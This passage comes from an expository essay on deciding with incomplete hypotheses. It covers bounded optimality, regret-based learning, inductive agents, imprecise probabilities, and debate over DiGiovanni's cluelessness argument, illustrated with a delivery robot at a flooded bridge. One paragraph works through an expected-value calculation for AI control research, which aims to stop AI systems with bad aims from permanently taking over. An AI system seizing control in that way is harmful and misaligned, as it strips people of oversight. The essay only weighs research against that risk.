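Russell and Subramanian thought this regress came from applying Good's standard to one decision at a time. A designer can choose the agent's program in advance, and the agent then only has to run it. Let *M* be the machine, and let p(*E*) be the probability that it will face environment *E*. A program *l* is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that *M* can run has a higher value of

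V(*l*) = p(*E*₁) × U(*l*, *E*₁) + … + p(*E*ₙ) × U(*l*, *E*ₙ)

where U(*l*, *E*) is the utility of everything that happens when *M* runs *l* in *E*, including the effects of delay. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it would lose on time. Among the programs that fit in a computer's memory, at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules. Nobody knows which it is, but the standard asks for nothing that the machine can't do.

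Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program in simpler cases. Suppose a machine has three procedures for making a decision, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If it has exactly 8 seconds, it should run only the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing, so its expected reward is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one raises the expected reward to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the machine has a rough answer ready if the deadline comes early. In a simulated mail-sorting machine, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network at the most productive letter rate, with no extra computing power.

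The designer doesn't need to know how the deadline is distributed. The machine can run programs built for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on, in that order. Russell and Subramanian proved that, on a machine that is faster by a large enough constant factor (four in this example), the sequence does as well as a program built for any particular distribution. Something must signal that time is up, as the water does when it reaches the robot's wheels.

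A program can also deal with a danger that it has no hypothesis about. A robot with the rule "Take the detour if the river suddenly stops rising" would avoid the log jam without representing logs. But its designers would have a reason to include this rule only if some of the environments they considered contained rivers that behave this way. Because the designers supply the environments and the probabilities, they now face the problem of the incomplete list. They have more time than the robot, but as embedded agents they can also leave out environments that matter.

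### Choosing by regret

Without probabilities for the environments, a designer can still compare options by their regret against the best option in the column that turns out to be true. On the full table, the regrets are:

| Option | Bridge sound | Bridge weak | Something unlisted | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 110 | 130 | 130 |
| Detour | 40 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Stay | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

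The *minimax regret* rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the detour. Maxmin kept the robot on the bank when there was no limit on the unlisted column's probability, but minimax regret also includes what the robot would lose by staying if the bridge were sound. In this table, minimax regret favors the detour even without the unlisted column, but that result depends on these payoffs, and the rule does not protect against omitted hypotheses in general.

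The rule doesn't take into account how likely each column is. If the robot gave a 99% probability to the bridge being sound and 1% to its being weak, crossing would have an expected payoff of 98.5, but the rule would still select the detour. Its choice also depends on which other options are listed. Suppose the robot has a raft, worth 120 if the log jam bursts and −100 otherwise. The best payoff in the third column is now 120, so the largest regrets become 220 for crossing, 100 for the detour, 90 for staying and 200 for the raft. The rule now selects staying on the bank, although the payoffs for staying and for the detour haven't changed and the raft is a poor choice. This is a real weakness because an agent that can't list every hypothesis probably can't list every option either.

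### Learning from advisers

Regret is more useful when the agent chooses repeatedly. Suppose *N* advisers each recommend an option in each of *T* rounds. An adviser could be a person, a program or a fixed rule such as "always cross". After each round, the agent sees the loss, between 0 and 1, that each recommendation caused or would have caused. Its regret is its total loss minus the best adviser's total loss.

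The *exponential-weights algorithm* keeps a running total *L*ᵢ of each adviser's losses. In every round, it follows adviser *i* with a probability proportional to

exp(−η × *L*ᵢ)

where η is a positive number that controls how quickly the algorithm abandons advisers who do badly. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) credits the method to Vovk in 1990, with later developments by Littlestone and Warmuth and by Freund and Schapire. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the standard bound, from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 textbook:

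Expected regret ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8

A small η makes the first term large, because the agent takes a long time to drop bad advisers. A large η makes the second term large, because the agent overreacts to luck. Setting η to √(8 ln *N* / *T*) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √((*T* ln *N*)/2). With 10 advisers and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. With this η, an adviser whose total loss is 100 higher than another's has about 1/73 of the other's weight.

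The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes and every set of recommendations, so it doesn't depend on any adviser being right. The robot's payoffs range from −100 to 100, a span of 200 points, which makes the bound about 2.1 points per delivery. If log jams sometimes burst, the robot will still do nearly as well as its best adviser, even if no adviser accounts for log jams.

The bettor from the second section, which relied on updating, kept paying 0.60 for a bet worth 0.50, and over 10,000 tosses it would lose about 1,000. If an agent instead used exponential weights with two advisers, "always buy" and "never buy", its expected total loss would be at most about 59. This agent weights its advisers by what their advice earns, whereas the bettor weighted its hypotheses by how well they forecast the coin. Exponential weights reduces to Bayes' rule when η is 1 and an adviser's loss is −ln(*p*),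 where *p* is the probability the adviser gave to what happened.

These guarantees don't ensure good results if every adviser is bad, because the robot may do only as well as the best of them. The robot also sees only what happens on the route it takes, so it has to try unpromising routes to find out about them. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a bound of √(7*Tk* ln *k*) for EXP3, a version of the algorithm for this case, where *k* is the number of options. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 1,270, almost 12 times the earlier figure.

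The agent must also be unpredictable. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) notes that a learner that doesn't randomize cannot keep its regret low against an opponent that adapts to it. With two options, such an opponent can assign a loss of 1 to whichever option the learner is about to choose and 0 to the other. After 10,000 rounds, the learner has lost 10,000, while always choosing the better of the two options would have lost at most 5,000.

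### When the environment reacts

Regret compares what the agent got with what another choice would have given it in the same circumstances. This comparison makes sense if the agent's choices don't affect those circumstances. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives weather prediction as an example of this, and the stock market as an example where choices do affect the circumstances.

Suppose that whenever the robot crosses the bridge, it brings down rubble that makes every route worth −50 the next day. A robot that crosses every day gets −50 a day after the first, but has no regret on those days because no other route would have been better that day. If it had taken the detour every day, it would have earned 60 a day. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that keeps its regret low in this way. It finds an action that makes every option bad in the next round and keeps repeating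 it.

"Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary: from Regret to Policy Regret" proposes a different measure, *policy regret*, which compares the agent's total loss with the loss it would have had if it had followed the alternative from the start and the environment had reacted to that. The paper proves that no algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment. Suppose the agent's first action is *y* with positive probability *p*, and the environment gives a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was *y*, and 0 otherwise. The agent's ordinary regret is zero, because its later actions don't affect its losses. Its expected policy regret grows in proportion to *p* × *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, because always taking any other action would have given no loss.

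If the environment reacts only to the last *m* choices, Arora and colleagues can fix the problem by having the agent repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than *m* and learn only from the block's average loss. Actions from earlier blocks can affect only the first *m* rounds of each block. For a fixed list of options, policy regret grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), so the average shortfall per round still shrinks to zero, though more slowly than average ordinary regret does. This method would work for a bridge that recovers after a few days of rest.

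An agent with low regret can still earn low rewards. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give a version of Newcomb's problem with two options. If the agent takes option A with probability *p*, then A is worth 1/4 + *p*/2, and B is always worth *p*/4 more than A. An agent certain to take A gets 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, because B would have paid 1. An agent certain to take B gets 1/4 and has no regret. Decision theorists disagree about what is rational in Newcomb's problem, but a standard that favors the agent with the smaller reward needs defence. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard and don't compare the agent's reward with what it would have got from options it didn't take.

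### Hypotheses that recommend and promise

The theory is about an agent that faces a sequence of decision problems, each with a finite list of options. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a procedure rather than a description of the world. It outputs a *recommendation*, which is one of the options, and a *promise*, which is a predicted reward for taking that option. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as every program that runs within some time limit.

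Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions. The first is that it does not overestimate. If *e*ₜ is the agent's estimate in round *t* and *r*ₜ is its reward, then the average

[(*e*₁ − *r*₁) + … + (*e*_T − *r*_T)] / *T*

must not stay above zero as *T* grows. An agent could meet this condition alone by choosing badly and expecting little.

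The second condition, *coverage*, applies to any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum of (reward − promise) over the rounds in which the agent tested it. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit. Since one test can lower the record by at most 1, this requires infinitely many tests.

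For example, suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π and a known reward *x*, which varies from round to round. Under standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which may be infeasible. One hypothesis always recommends the known reward and promises exactly *x*. Its record on any test is zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, this hypothesis gets an average reward of about 0.50 per test and its record rises, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

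The agent must therefore estimate at least the larger of 1/2 and *x* in the long run, and since it is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn that much. To do so, it must take the digit when *x* is below 1/2 and the known amount when *x* is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Neither hypothesis contains any mathematics about π. A robot with no time to work through the engineer's drawings could in principle learn to bet sensibly on bridges in the same way.

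The *Simplified Adversarial Offer* shows why the theory doesn't require agents to know the value of every option. The agent can take a sure 1/2 or a box. The box pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure 1/2 in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic, knows every logical consequence of its situation, and takes the better option. If it knows it will take the sure 1/2, it also knows the box would pay 1, so it takes the box. If it knows it will take the box, it also knows the box would pay 0, so it takes the sure 1/2. Either way, its choice contradicts what it knows, so no such agent can exist.

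An inductive agent avoids this difficulty. One hypothesis recommends the sure 1/2 and promises a reward of 1/2, which the agent always gets by following it. The agent must therefore earn at least 1/2 on average in the long run. It gets 0 whenever it takes the box, so it has to take the sure 1/2 in almost every round. Its regret by the usual measure is then 1/2 per round, because the box would have given it 1.

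The same reasoning gives a general theorem. If in every round the agent can easily identify an option whose reward is at least some easily computed amount, its long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. Staying on the bank gives a reward of 30 in all three columns, so the robot will average at least 30 per delivery in the long run, even if it never considers the possibility of a log jam. The theorem also implies that nobody can keep extracting money from the agent in the long run if it can always walk away.

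Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. The agent keeps an account for each hypothesis. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, deducts the bid from that bidder's account and adds the reward received. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money and stop winning, but small allowances let them be tested again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses in its set.

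### Testing compared with updating

An inductive agent can test a hypothesis's promises only by following its recommendations, whereas a Bayesian agent can revise its credence in every hypothesis after every observation, whatever action it took. But the inductive agent doesn't need likelihoods or a true hypothesis, and its assessments of different hypotheses don't have to add up to one. It still needs a set of hypotheses, and if none of them recommends the detour when the river suddenly stops rising, the theory doesn't require the agent to discover that rule.

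Testing also solves the problem of the robot in the second section, which took the detour every day and never learned that the bridge was sound. A hypothesis that recommends crossing and promises 100 would outbid the robot's estimate of 60 every day, so the robot would have to test it. Since the bridge is sound, the promise would hold, and the robot would have to start crossing.

The agent needs promises because the rounds differ. Suppose that in each round the agent picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. If it tests "take the largest" only on lists of small numbers and a worse policy only on lists of large numbers, the worse policy can have the higher average. Comparing each reward with a promise made for that list removes the distortion. Assigning the tests at random would also remove it, but that requires randomness the environment cannot predict, and the theory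 does not rely on such randomness.

The drawback is that the agent has to follow bad advice. If the bridge is weak every day, each test of "Cross, and expect 100" leaves the robot 110 worse off than taking the detour. The tests can become rarer, so that the average loss per choice approaches zero, but that is little help if the first test destroys the robot.

The guarantees also hold only in the limit. An agent could choose at random for its first million rounds and still meet both conditions. In one allowance schedule that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. If the first hypothesis always promises 1/2 and delivers it, the tenth can't outbid it until its allowances add up to more than 1/2, which takes more than 10²¹ rounds. Larger allowances would speed this up, but the proof bounds the agent's overestimation by the total allowance paid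 out, so they would also loosen that bound in the early rounds.

Finally, the theory is about *myopic* choice, in which the agent learns to maximize its reward in the current round without regard to later ones. If each crossing loosened the bolts a little, the agent would ignore that damage when deciding whether to cross. Arora and colleagues' policy regret does count such effects, but they can guarantee a good result only when rewards depend on a limited number of the agent's most recent choices.

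### A choice made only once

For a single round with ten advisers, the exponential-weights bound is √((ln 10)/2), or about 1.07. No loss can exceed 1, so the bound rules out no outcome. Averaged over rounds, the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 115 of them. If the robot will face a flooded bridge only once, it can't use theorems about long records to decide what to do.

The stopping rule still applies but requires probabilities for what the robot might learn, and minimax regret still applies but requires payoffs for every column. Bounded optimality also applies, because it averages a program's performance over the environments it might face, even if it runs in only one. If the designers send out a thousand robots and each meets one flood, the choice is repeated for the designers although not for any robot. They can compare how different programs did and install the best one.

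How far that record supports a particular crossing depends on which cases count as similar to it. A program that crosses may have an excellent record on wet-weather deliveries over bridges, but no record on deliveries where the river had suddenly stopped rising. A robot that has never thought of a log jam has no reason to treat those cases separately.

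## Suspending judgment and choosing on other grounds

A robot that meets a single flood, with no relevant record, may be unable to tell whether crossing is better than the detour. According to the fourth view, an agent whose hypotheses are too incomplete to support a ranking should choose on some other basis rather than invent one.

### Every option that could be best

Isaac Levi developed a version of this view in *Hard Choices* (1986). His rule of *E-admissibility* keeps every option that maximizes expected utility under at least one distribution in the agent's credal set, and discards the rest.

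Suppose again that the probability of a sound bridge lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The break-even point of 11/15, or about 0.733, falls inside this range, so the robot keeps both crossing and the detour as options. It rules out staying, which is never best. On Levi's account, the robot then suspends judgment about which remaining option is better, rather than judging them equally good, and turns to a secondary criterion. Levi favored security, which compares the options by their worst payoffs. These are −50 for crossing and 60 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

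Maxmin expected utility also selected the detour, but Levi considers the worst case only after his first test has removed some options, and this can change the result. Suppose an agent can take a bet that pays 100 if the bridge is sound, a bet that pays 100 if it is weak, or a sure 40, and its probability for "sound" can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The lowest expected payoffs are 10, 10 and 40, so maxmin selects the sure 40. Levi's rule discards it because, at every probability in that range, one of the two bets has an expected payoff of at least 50.

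If the robot also puts no limit on the probability of the unlisted third column, all three of its original options survive, because staying is best once that column is likely enough. Its hypotheses then give it no reason to prefer one option to another. Under the security criterion, as under maxmin, the robot would stay on the bank, but it can't apply that criterion without knowing the payoffs in the third column. Its designers might prefer a secondary criterion that doesn't depend on those payoffs, such as a rule against risking other people's property.

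### Equal, incomparable, or hard to call

Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them or unsure which is better, though people often describe it as one of these. A small improvement to one option helps to tell the three states apart.

Suppose the detour becomes slightly more valuable, perhaps because it has a charging point. If the robot's credence that the bridge is sound is exactly 11/15, crossing and the original detour are equally good, so any improvement makes the detour better. If its credence is 0.75, crossing is worth 62.5. The robot thinks crossing is better but has little confidence in this, since a slightly lower credence would reverse the ranking. It would switch to the detour only if the improvement were larger than 2.5. If the robot has the whole interval from 0.6 to 0.9, an improvement of 1 moves the break-even point from 0.733 to 0.74,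 which is still inside the interval, so neither option becomes better.

| Robot's probability for "sound" | Detour worth 60 | Detour worth 61 | Detour worth 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 11/15 (equal) | Tie | Detour | Detour |
| Exactly 0.75 (low confidence) | Cross | Cross | Detour |
| 0.6 to 0.9 (incomparable) | Neither better | Neither better | Neither better |

With the interval, the detour becomes better under every distribution only if it gains more than 25.

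The difference matters when an agent has no idea which option is favored by effects it hasn't thought of. A common response is to treat those effects as cancelling out and act on any small advantage the agent can see. This is correct if the unknown effects make the options equal. If they make the options incomparable, a small visible advantage, like the charging point, doesn't settle which option is better overall.

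### From coarse hypotheses to no ranking

In a 2025 essay series, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this is the usual situation for an *impartial altruist*, someone who wants the best total consequences for everyone, however distant in space or time. He later condensed the argument into three premises.

An agent is justified in preferring option A to option B because of their total consequences only if it in some sense expects that an idealized version of itself, able to take all the possible consequences into account, would give A the higher expected value. The agent doesn't have to calculate this value, but it isn't enough that A seems good or follows a sensible rule of thumb, unless the agent has reason to think that the rule tracks total consequences.

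The second premise is that an agent with a coarse enough understanding of the consequences has no grounds for this expectation. It shouldn't assign the options precise expected values or force itself to make a best guess about which is better.

The third premise is that human understanding of total consequences is this coarse. If all three premises are true, nobody is justified in preferring one option to another on impartial altruistic grounds.

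DiGiovanni models how coarse hypotheses lead to incomparable options in a similar way to Levi. The agent lists its hypotheses, adds a catch-all, and imagines more specific scenarios within each one. It gives each scenario a value, but represents how likely the scenarios are with a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. Option A is better than option B only if A has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set, a condition called *maximality*.

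He applies this to research on AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if they have bad aims. In one of his calculations, the research lowers the probability that AI systems permanently take over by 0.02. It raises the probability of a future run by benevolent humans by 0.01, of one run by malevolent humans by 0.001, and of all other outcomes by 0.009. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the research changes expected value by

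−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the benevolent human future is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122. The sign changes when that future is worth 1.42. DiGiovanni considers every value from 0.2 to 2 reasonable, since "benevolent humans" covers many possible societies. He is also unsure whether the research would make a takeover less likely.

The catch-all makes the intervals wider. An altruist who discovers an unexpected danger in a project has learned something about the other possibilities they have missed, but it is unclear how much more pessimistic they should become. People may also be more likely to notice hypotheses that interest them or that their friends discuss. DiGiovanni argues that there are reasons to correct for these biases in several directions and no principled way to weigh the corrections. For the same reason, he rejects the idea that unknown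 effects cancel out.

The ranges in DiGiovanni's calculation are his own rough guesses, and the conclusion depends on how wide they are. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that the far future should have priority, say that no reasonable degree of imprecision undermines the case for reducing risks from AI. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily efforts to reduce these risks could backfire.

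DiGiovanni also limits the argument by allowing that someone who treats a headache or chooses a present for an old friend can judge which option is better for that purpose, despite missing countless possible consequences. Such judgments can be justified where people understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success. He has since stressed that these cases differ from judging total consequences in degree. Two options become incomparable when their ranking depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. If the robot's goals cover only the parcel and its own safety, knowledge of bridges and a record of deliveries may be enough to narrow its interval, but they would not be enough if it had to count every later effect of the delivery on everyone.

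DiGiovanni argues that suspending judgment can make a practical difference. Even if no option is better, other values such as honesty and compassion still apply, and they may favor a different option from the one the agent was going to take. This is a reply to the objection that the agent may as well do what it was going to do anyway. For an altruist, these values play the role that security plays for Levi.

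### A pair of bets

Adam Elga objects to the starting point of both arguments. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), he argues that a rational agent must have a single probability for each proposition, even where its evidence is poor. His example of poor evidence is a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next item is to be toothpaste, and a wide interval of probabilities seems natural.

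Elga then considers two bets on some hypothesis H, which someone offers to the agent one immediately after the other:

| Bet | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Suppose an agent is offered two bets on a hypothesis H, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false, so taking both guarantees a gain of $5. If *p* is the probability of H, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. Bet A is favorable when *p* is below 0.6, and bet B is favorable when *p* is above 0.4. At least one of these conditions always holds, so an agent with a single probability never refuses both bets. But if an agent's probabilities run from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet is worth anything from −$5 to $10. For each bet, declining is best under some of those probabilities,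 so a permissive rule allows the agent to refuse both. Elga thinks this can't be rational for someone who knew from the start that both bets were coming.

An agent with a single probability doesn't always take the guaranteed gain either. If *p* is 0.8, bet A has an expected value of −$5 and bet B has an expected value of $10, so the agent takes only B and risks losing $10. Elga objects specifically to agents that refuse both bets, since taking both would have left them $5 better off whatever happened.

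If the agent decides on both bets together, Levi's rule forbids refusing both, as Elga thinks it should. Refusing both is never best, because it is worth 0 and taking both is worth 5 under every distribution. The difficulty arises when the agent evaluates each bet separately, since it may then refuse both. It could avoid this by planning to take both and keeping to the plan, and both steps would be permissible. Elga objects to rules that make the second choice depend on the first. Refusing A doesn't change the agent's evidence about H or what it can win from B, so he thinks it should not affect whether the agent may refuse B.

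DiGiovanni responds to a related argument that an agent with incomparable options will make a series of trades that leave it worse off. He replies that an agent free to choose either of two options can choose the one that avoids the loss. The same reply works for Elga's bets if the agent expects the second bet and remembers its plan. An embedded agent may not expect the second bet, and then it can't plan for the pair. An agent with a single probability has an advantage in that case, because it would still take at least one of the bets. This is a reason to want a single probability, but it doesn't help the agent decide which probability its evidence supports.

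### Leaving out what cannot be assessed

Jesse Clifton thinks an agent that can't compare two options overall can still have a reason to choose one of them. Suppose that donating to a malaria charity would save lives in the next few years, but the donor has no idea whether the later effects would be better or worse than those of keeping the money. Under Clifton's proposal, called *bracketing*, the later effects give the donor no reason either way, but the near-term effects still give the donor a reason to donate.

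The donor still suspends judgment about the total, but chooses based on the part they can assess, without assuming that the later effects cancel out.

DiGiovanni's main objection is that the effects can be divided up in many ways. The donor could instead pick one possible future with an enormous happy population, note that the donation makes it slightly less likely, and set everything else aside. Bracketing would then favor keeping the money. To avoid this, its defenders need a reason to prefer one division to another. DiGiovanni also doubts that a bracketed reason is as strong as an ordinary one, because the donor still cares about the effects they have set aside.

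One way to make the division is by person. *Bottom-up bracketing* defends a version in which the agent judges which option is better for each individual, then adds up only the clear answers. *Top-down bracketing* instead uses the largest group of people whose combined welfare gives a clear answer. *Bottom-up bracketing* was one of three winners in an August 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, held by the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and work. The competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*).

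Suppose that option B is better than option A for Ann by 1. Compared with B, A changes Ben's welfare by *d* and Cal's by 5 − *d*, where *d* could be anything from −10 to 10. We can't tell whether A is better or worse for Ben, or whether it is better or worse for Cal, but we know it is better for the two of them together by 5, and for all three people by 4. Top-down bracketing favors A because we know A is better for the group of all three. Bottom-up bracketing favors B because Ann is the only individual for whom we know which option is better.

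The essay defends the bottom-up verdict by arguing that altruistic reasons come from particular people, and that only Ann has a definite complaint. But in this example, that means choosing an option known to be worse in total, which an impartial altruist may find hard to accept. DiGiovanni, one of the three judges, wrote that the essay moved him towards the bottom-up version. But he expects the versions with the best philosophical support will rarely favor one option in practice, because a donation will be good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Another judge, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, questioned how to pick out the individuals. If we define a person as "whoever would do best under B", then choosing A is guaranteed to be worse for that person.

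### Reasons without a total

Another reply to DiGiovanni is that an agent can compare two options without adding up their consequences. People usually compare options by finding a reason for one of them and checking whether any reason for the other defeats it. A donor may know that a charity reduces child deaths and know of no comparably strong reason against supporting it. There might be an undiscovered reason, but there might also be an undiscovered law of astrophysics that would prevent the sun from rising, and people still expect it to rise. On this account, reasons are *asymmetric* when the known ones clearly favor one side, and that can justify a preference even though the agent can't add up all the consequences.

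In a September 2026 reply, DiGiovanni accepted that there are reasons for particular options, but said that a preference requires the balance of reasons to favor one of them. He also denied relying on the mere possibility of undiscovered reasons, because new considerations have often reversed earlier judgments about large-scale effects. He takes this as evidence that the possibilities people have missed, or grasped only roughly, contain strong reasons on both sides.

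This reply seems right about the example of the sun. Astronomers have a well-tested account of why it rises, and they haven't repeatedly found reasons to think it might not. The argument from asymmetric reasons is more persuasive in cases like this one, which are the local cases DiGiovanni already allows. To extend it to total consequences, its defenders would have to show that known reasons usually still hold after later discoveries. Some have tried to show this for particular kinds of action. Education, for instance, equips people to notice and correct mistakes, so its benefits might be more likely to last than to reverse. But it also equips people who will use it to do harm, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger over the very long run.

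### Degrees of preference

Maximality can seem too abrupt. If the detour were worth 86, it would be better than crossing under every distribution from 0.6 to 0.9. If it were worth 84, the two would be incomparable, because crossing would be slightly better for probabilities near 0.9. Magnus Vinding, another of the winners, proposes that preferences should come in degrees. As Aldred and Tremlett relate, one of his suggested measures is

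(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) / (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range)

For the robot, the value of crossing ranges from 40 to 85, with a midpoint of 62.5 and a half-width of 22.5. The detour is worth exactly 60. The measure is (62.5 − 60) / 22.5, or about 0.11, which slightly favors crossing.

Clifton, the third judge, objected that the edges of a real agent's set of probabilities are too vague for such a measure to give clear answers. The robot's case supports him. If the lower edge of its interval is 0.55 instead of 0.6, the midpoint for crossing falls to 58.75 and the measure becomes about −0.05, which favors the detour. The measure also evaluates each option's range separately, even when the same unknown affects both. Suppose crossing came with a guaranteed bonus of 1. Crossing with the bonus is certainly better than crossing without it, but the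 measure is only 1/45, or about 0.02. Clifton suggested that it might be better to use the range of the difference between two options, which here is always exactly 1, but he warned that this method can produce circular rankings.

### Ruling options out unanimously

In the first-prize essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise probabilities and tries to show that they still support some preferences. Thornley treats the agent's credal set as the probabilities it could settle on after ideal reflection on its evidence. The agent can think of these as the opinions of better-informed successors. If all of them would rank one option above another, the agent is justified in preferring the first now.

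Unanimity rules out more options when the agent can also choose at random. Suppose the robot can edge onto the bridge and turn back if the bridge moves. Edging is slow, so it is worth 67 if the bridge is sound, and it is worth 32 if the bridge is weak. When the probability that the bridge is sound ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, edging is better than crossing at some probabilities and better than the detour at others, so maximality allows it, though it is never the best of the three. If the robot instead crosses with probability 1/4 and otherwise takes the detour, its expected payoff is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60 = 70 if the bridge is sound and 0.25 × (−50) + 0.75 × 60 = 32.5 if it is weak. Both payoffs are higher than those from edging, so the successors would all prefer this lottery.

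Under standard assumptions, if an option is not best under any probability in the set, some lottery is better than it under every probability in the set. This contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion that no preference based on total consequences is ever justified. Thornley recommends avoiding options that are never best and choosing one that is uniquely best under some probability in the set. This is close to Levi's rule.

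Clifton calls the argument neat, but he thinks being best under one probability is weak support for an option that may be terrible under another, and he would not let it override other moral considerations. He also doubts that an agent should have to prefer a lottery to an option when it doesn't prefer either of the lottery's possible results to that option. Once the lottery has selected crossing, the robot no longer has a reason to think crossing is better than edging onto the bridge. Thornley's rule uses lotteries only to exclude other options. It never requires an agent to choose a lottery, since a lottery is never uniquely best.

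It is also hard to tell which real options are never best. Thornley proposed comparing an option with slight variations of it. Reflection is unlikely to show that giving a charity exactly $5.00 is better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01, so he thought an agent could rule it out. A commenter pointed out that the $5.00 gift could fail to be better than these alternatives without being worse than either of them, and Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. The agent has to ask instead whether reflection could show that an option is at least tied for best among everything it could do. The robot can check this for a table with four rows, but a donor has too many possible uses for their money to check them all.

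All three judges said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000. One judge had written the argument the essays attacked, so the judges' verdict is weak evidence of whether that argument is sound.

If several options remain and no other moral consideration decides between them, Thornley would choose the one that does best under the probability the agent would give if forced to name one. A robot that would name 0.8 would therefore cross. Levi's security criterion selects the detour from the same two remaining options.

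## Estimating how much has been left out

Whether the robot should reserve probability for possibilities it hasn't listed or suspend judgment depends partly on whether an agent can have evidence about possibilities it has never thought of. With the stipulated payoffs, the robot should cross if its credence in the catch-all is below 1/13 and take the detour if it is above. Its table doesn't determine that credence, but a robot that has made 200 deliveries may remember how often something happened that it hadn't thought of, and there are several ways to estimate the credence from such a record.

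### Past surprises as evidence

Standard logic makes it hard for an agent to suspect that its list is incomplete. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, prove this for players who each consider only some of the possible courses of a game. In their model, players believe a statement if it is true in every course of play they consider. They can check the statement "There is something I am unaware of" only against propositions they can express, and they are aware of all of those, so they believe that nothing is missing even when a great deal is. The result depends on how the model represents unawareness, and Grant and Quiggin note that it fails in at least one rival framework.

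Grant and Quiggin's solution is to let players reason from experience as well as from logic. They count a statement as supported by *historical induction* if the player believes it was true in the past and doesn't believe it was ever false. A player who has become aware of something new knows that "There is something I am unaware of" was once true, and Grant and Quiggin prove that the statement is supported in this sense for every such player.

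Other people's oversights are also evidence that an agent has missed something itself. In one example, a buyer has thought of an innovation that would make a purchase more valuable, but not of a lawsuit that would make it costly. The owner has thought of the lawsuit but not the innovation. Both want to trade, and each can see that the other has missed something. Each therefore has some reason to think that their own list of possibilities is incomplete too.

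Induction can also support the opposite conclusion. A player who has solved many problems of one kind without a surprise may reasonably treat the next one as a small world in Savage's sense and maximize expected utility within it. However, a single past surprise satisfies Grant and Quiggin's definition, so almost every agent has inductive support for the claim that something is missing. The robot needs to know how likely the missing thing is to matter on this trip.

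### Rules for the next new kind

The mathematician Augustus De Morgan published a rule for this in 1838. After *T* observations, the probability that the next one will be of a new kind is 1/(*T* + 1). After 200 trips, this is 1/201, or about 0.005, so the robot should cross. But the rule ignores how many kinds have already turned up, so the answer would still be 1/201 if every trip had brought something new.

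Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell developed a more flexible rule in the 1990s. If *K* is the number of kinds seen so far, then

P(new kind next) = (α*K* + θ) / (*T* + θ)

and the probability of a known kind that has appeared *n* times is (*n* − α)/(*T* + θ). The number θ reflects how strongly the agent expects novelty at the outset. The number α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how much each discovery raises its expectation of more. De Morgan's rule is the case where α is 0 and θ is 1.

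Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable Under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes the rule using an urn that starts with one black ball of weight θ. When the agent draws a colored ball, which represents a known kind, it returns the ball with another of the same color. When it draws black, which represents something new, it returns the black ball, adds α to the black weight, and adds a ball of a new color with weight 1 − α.

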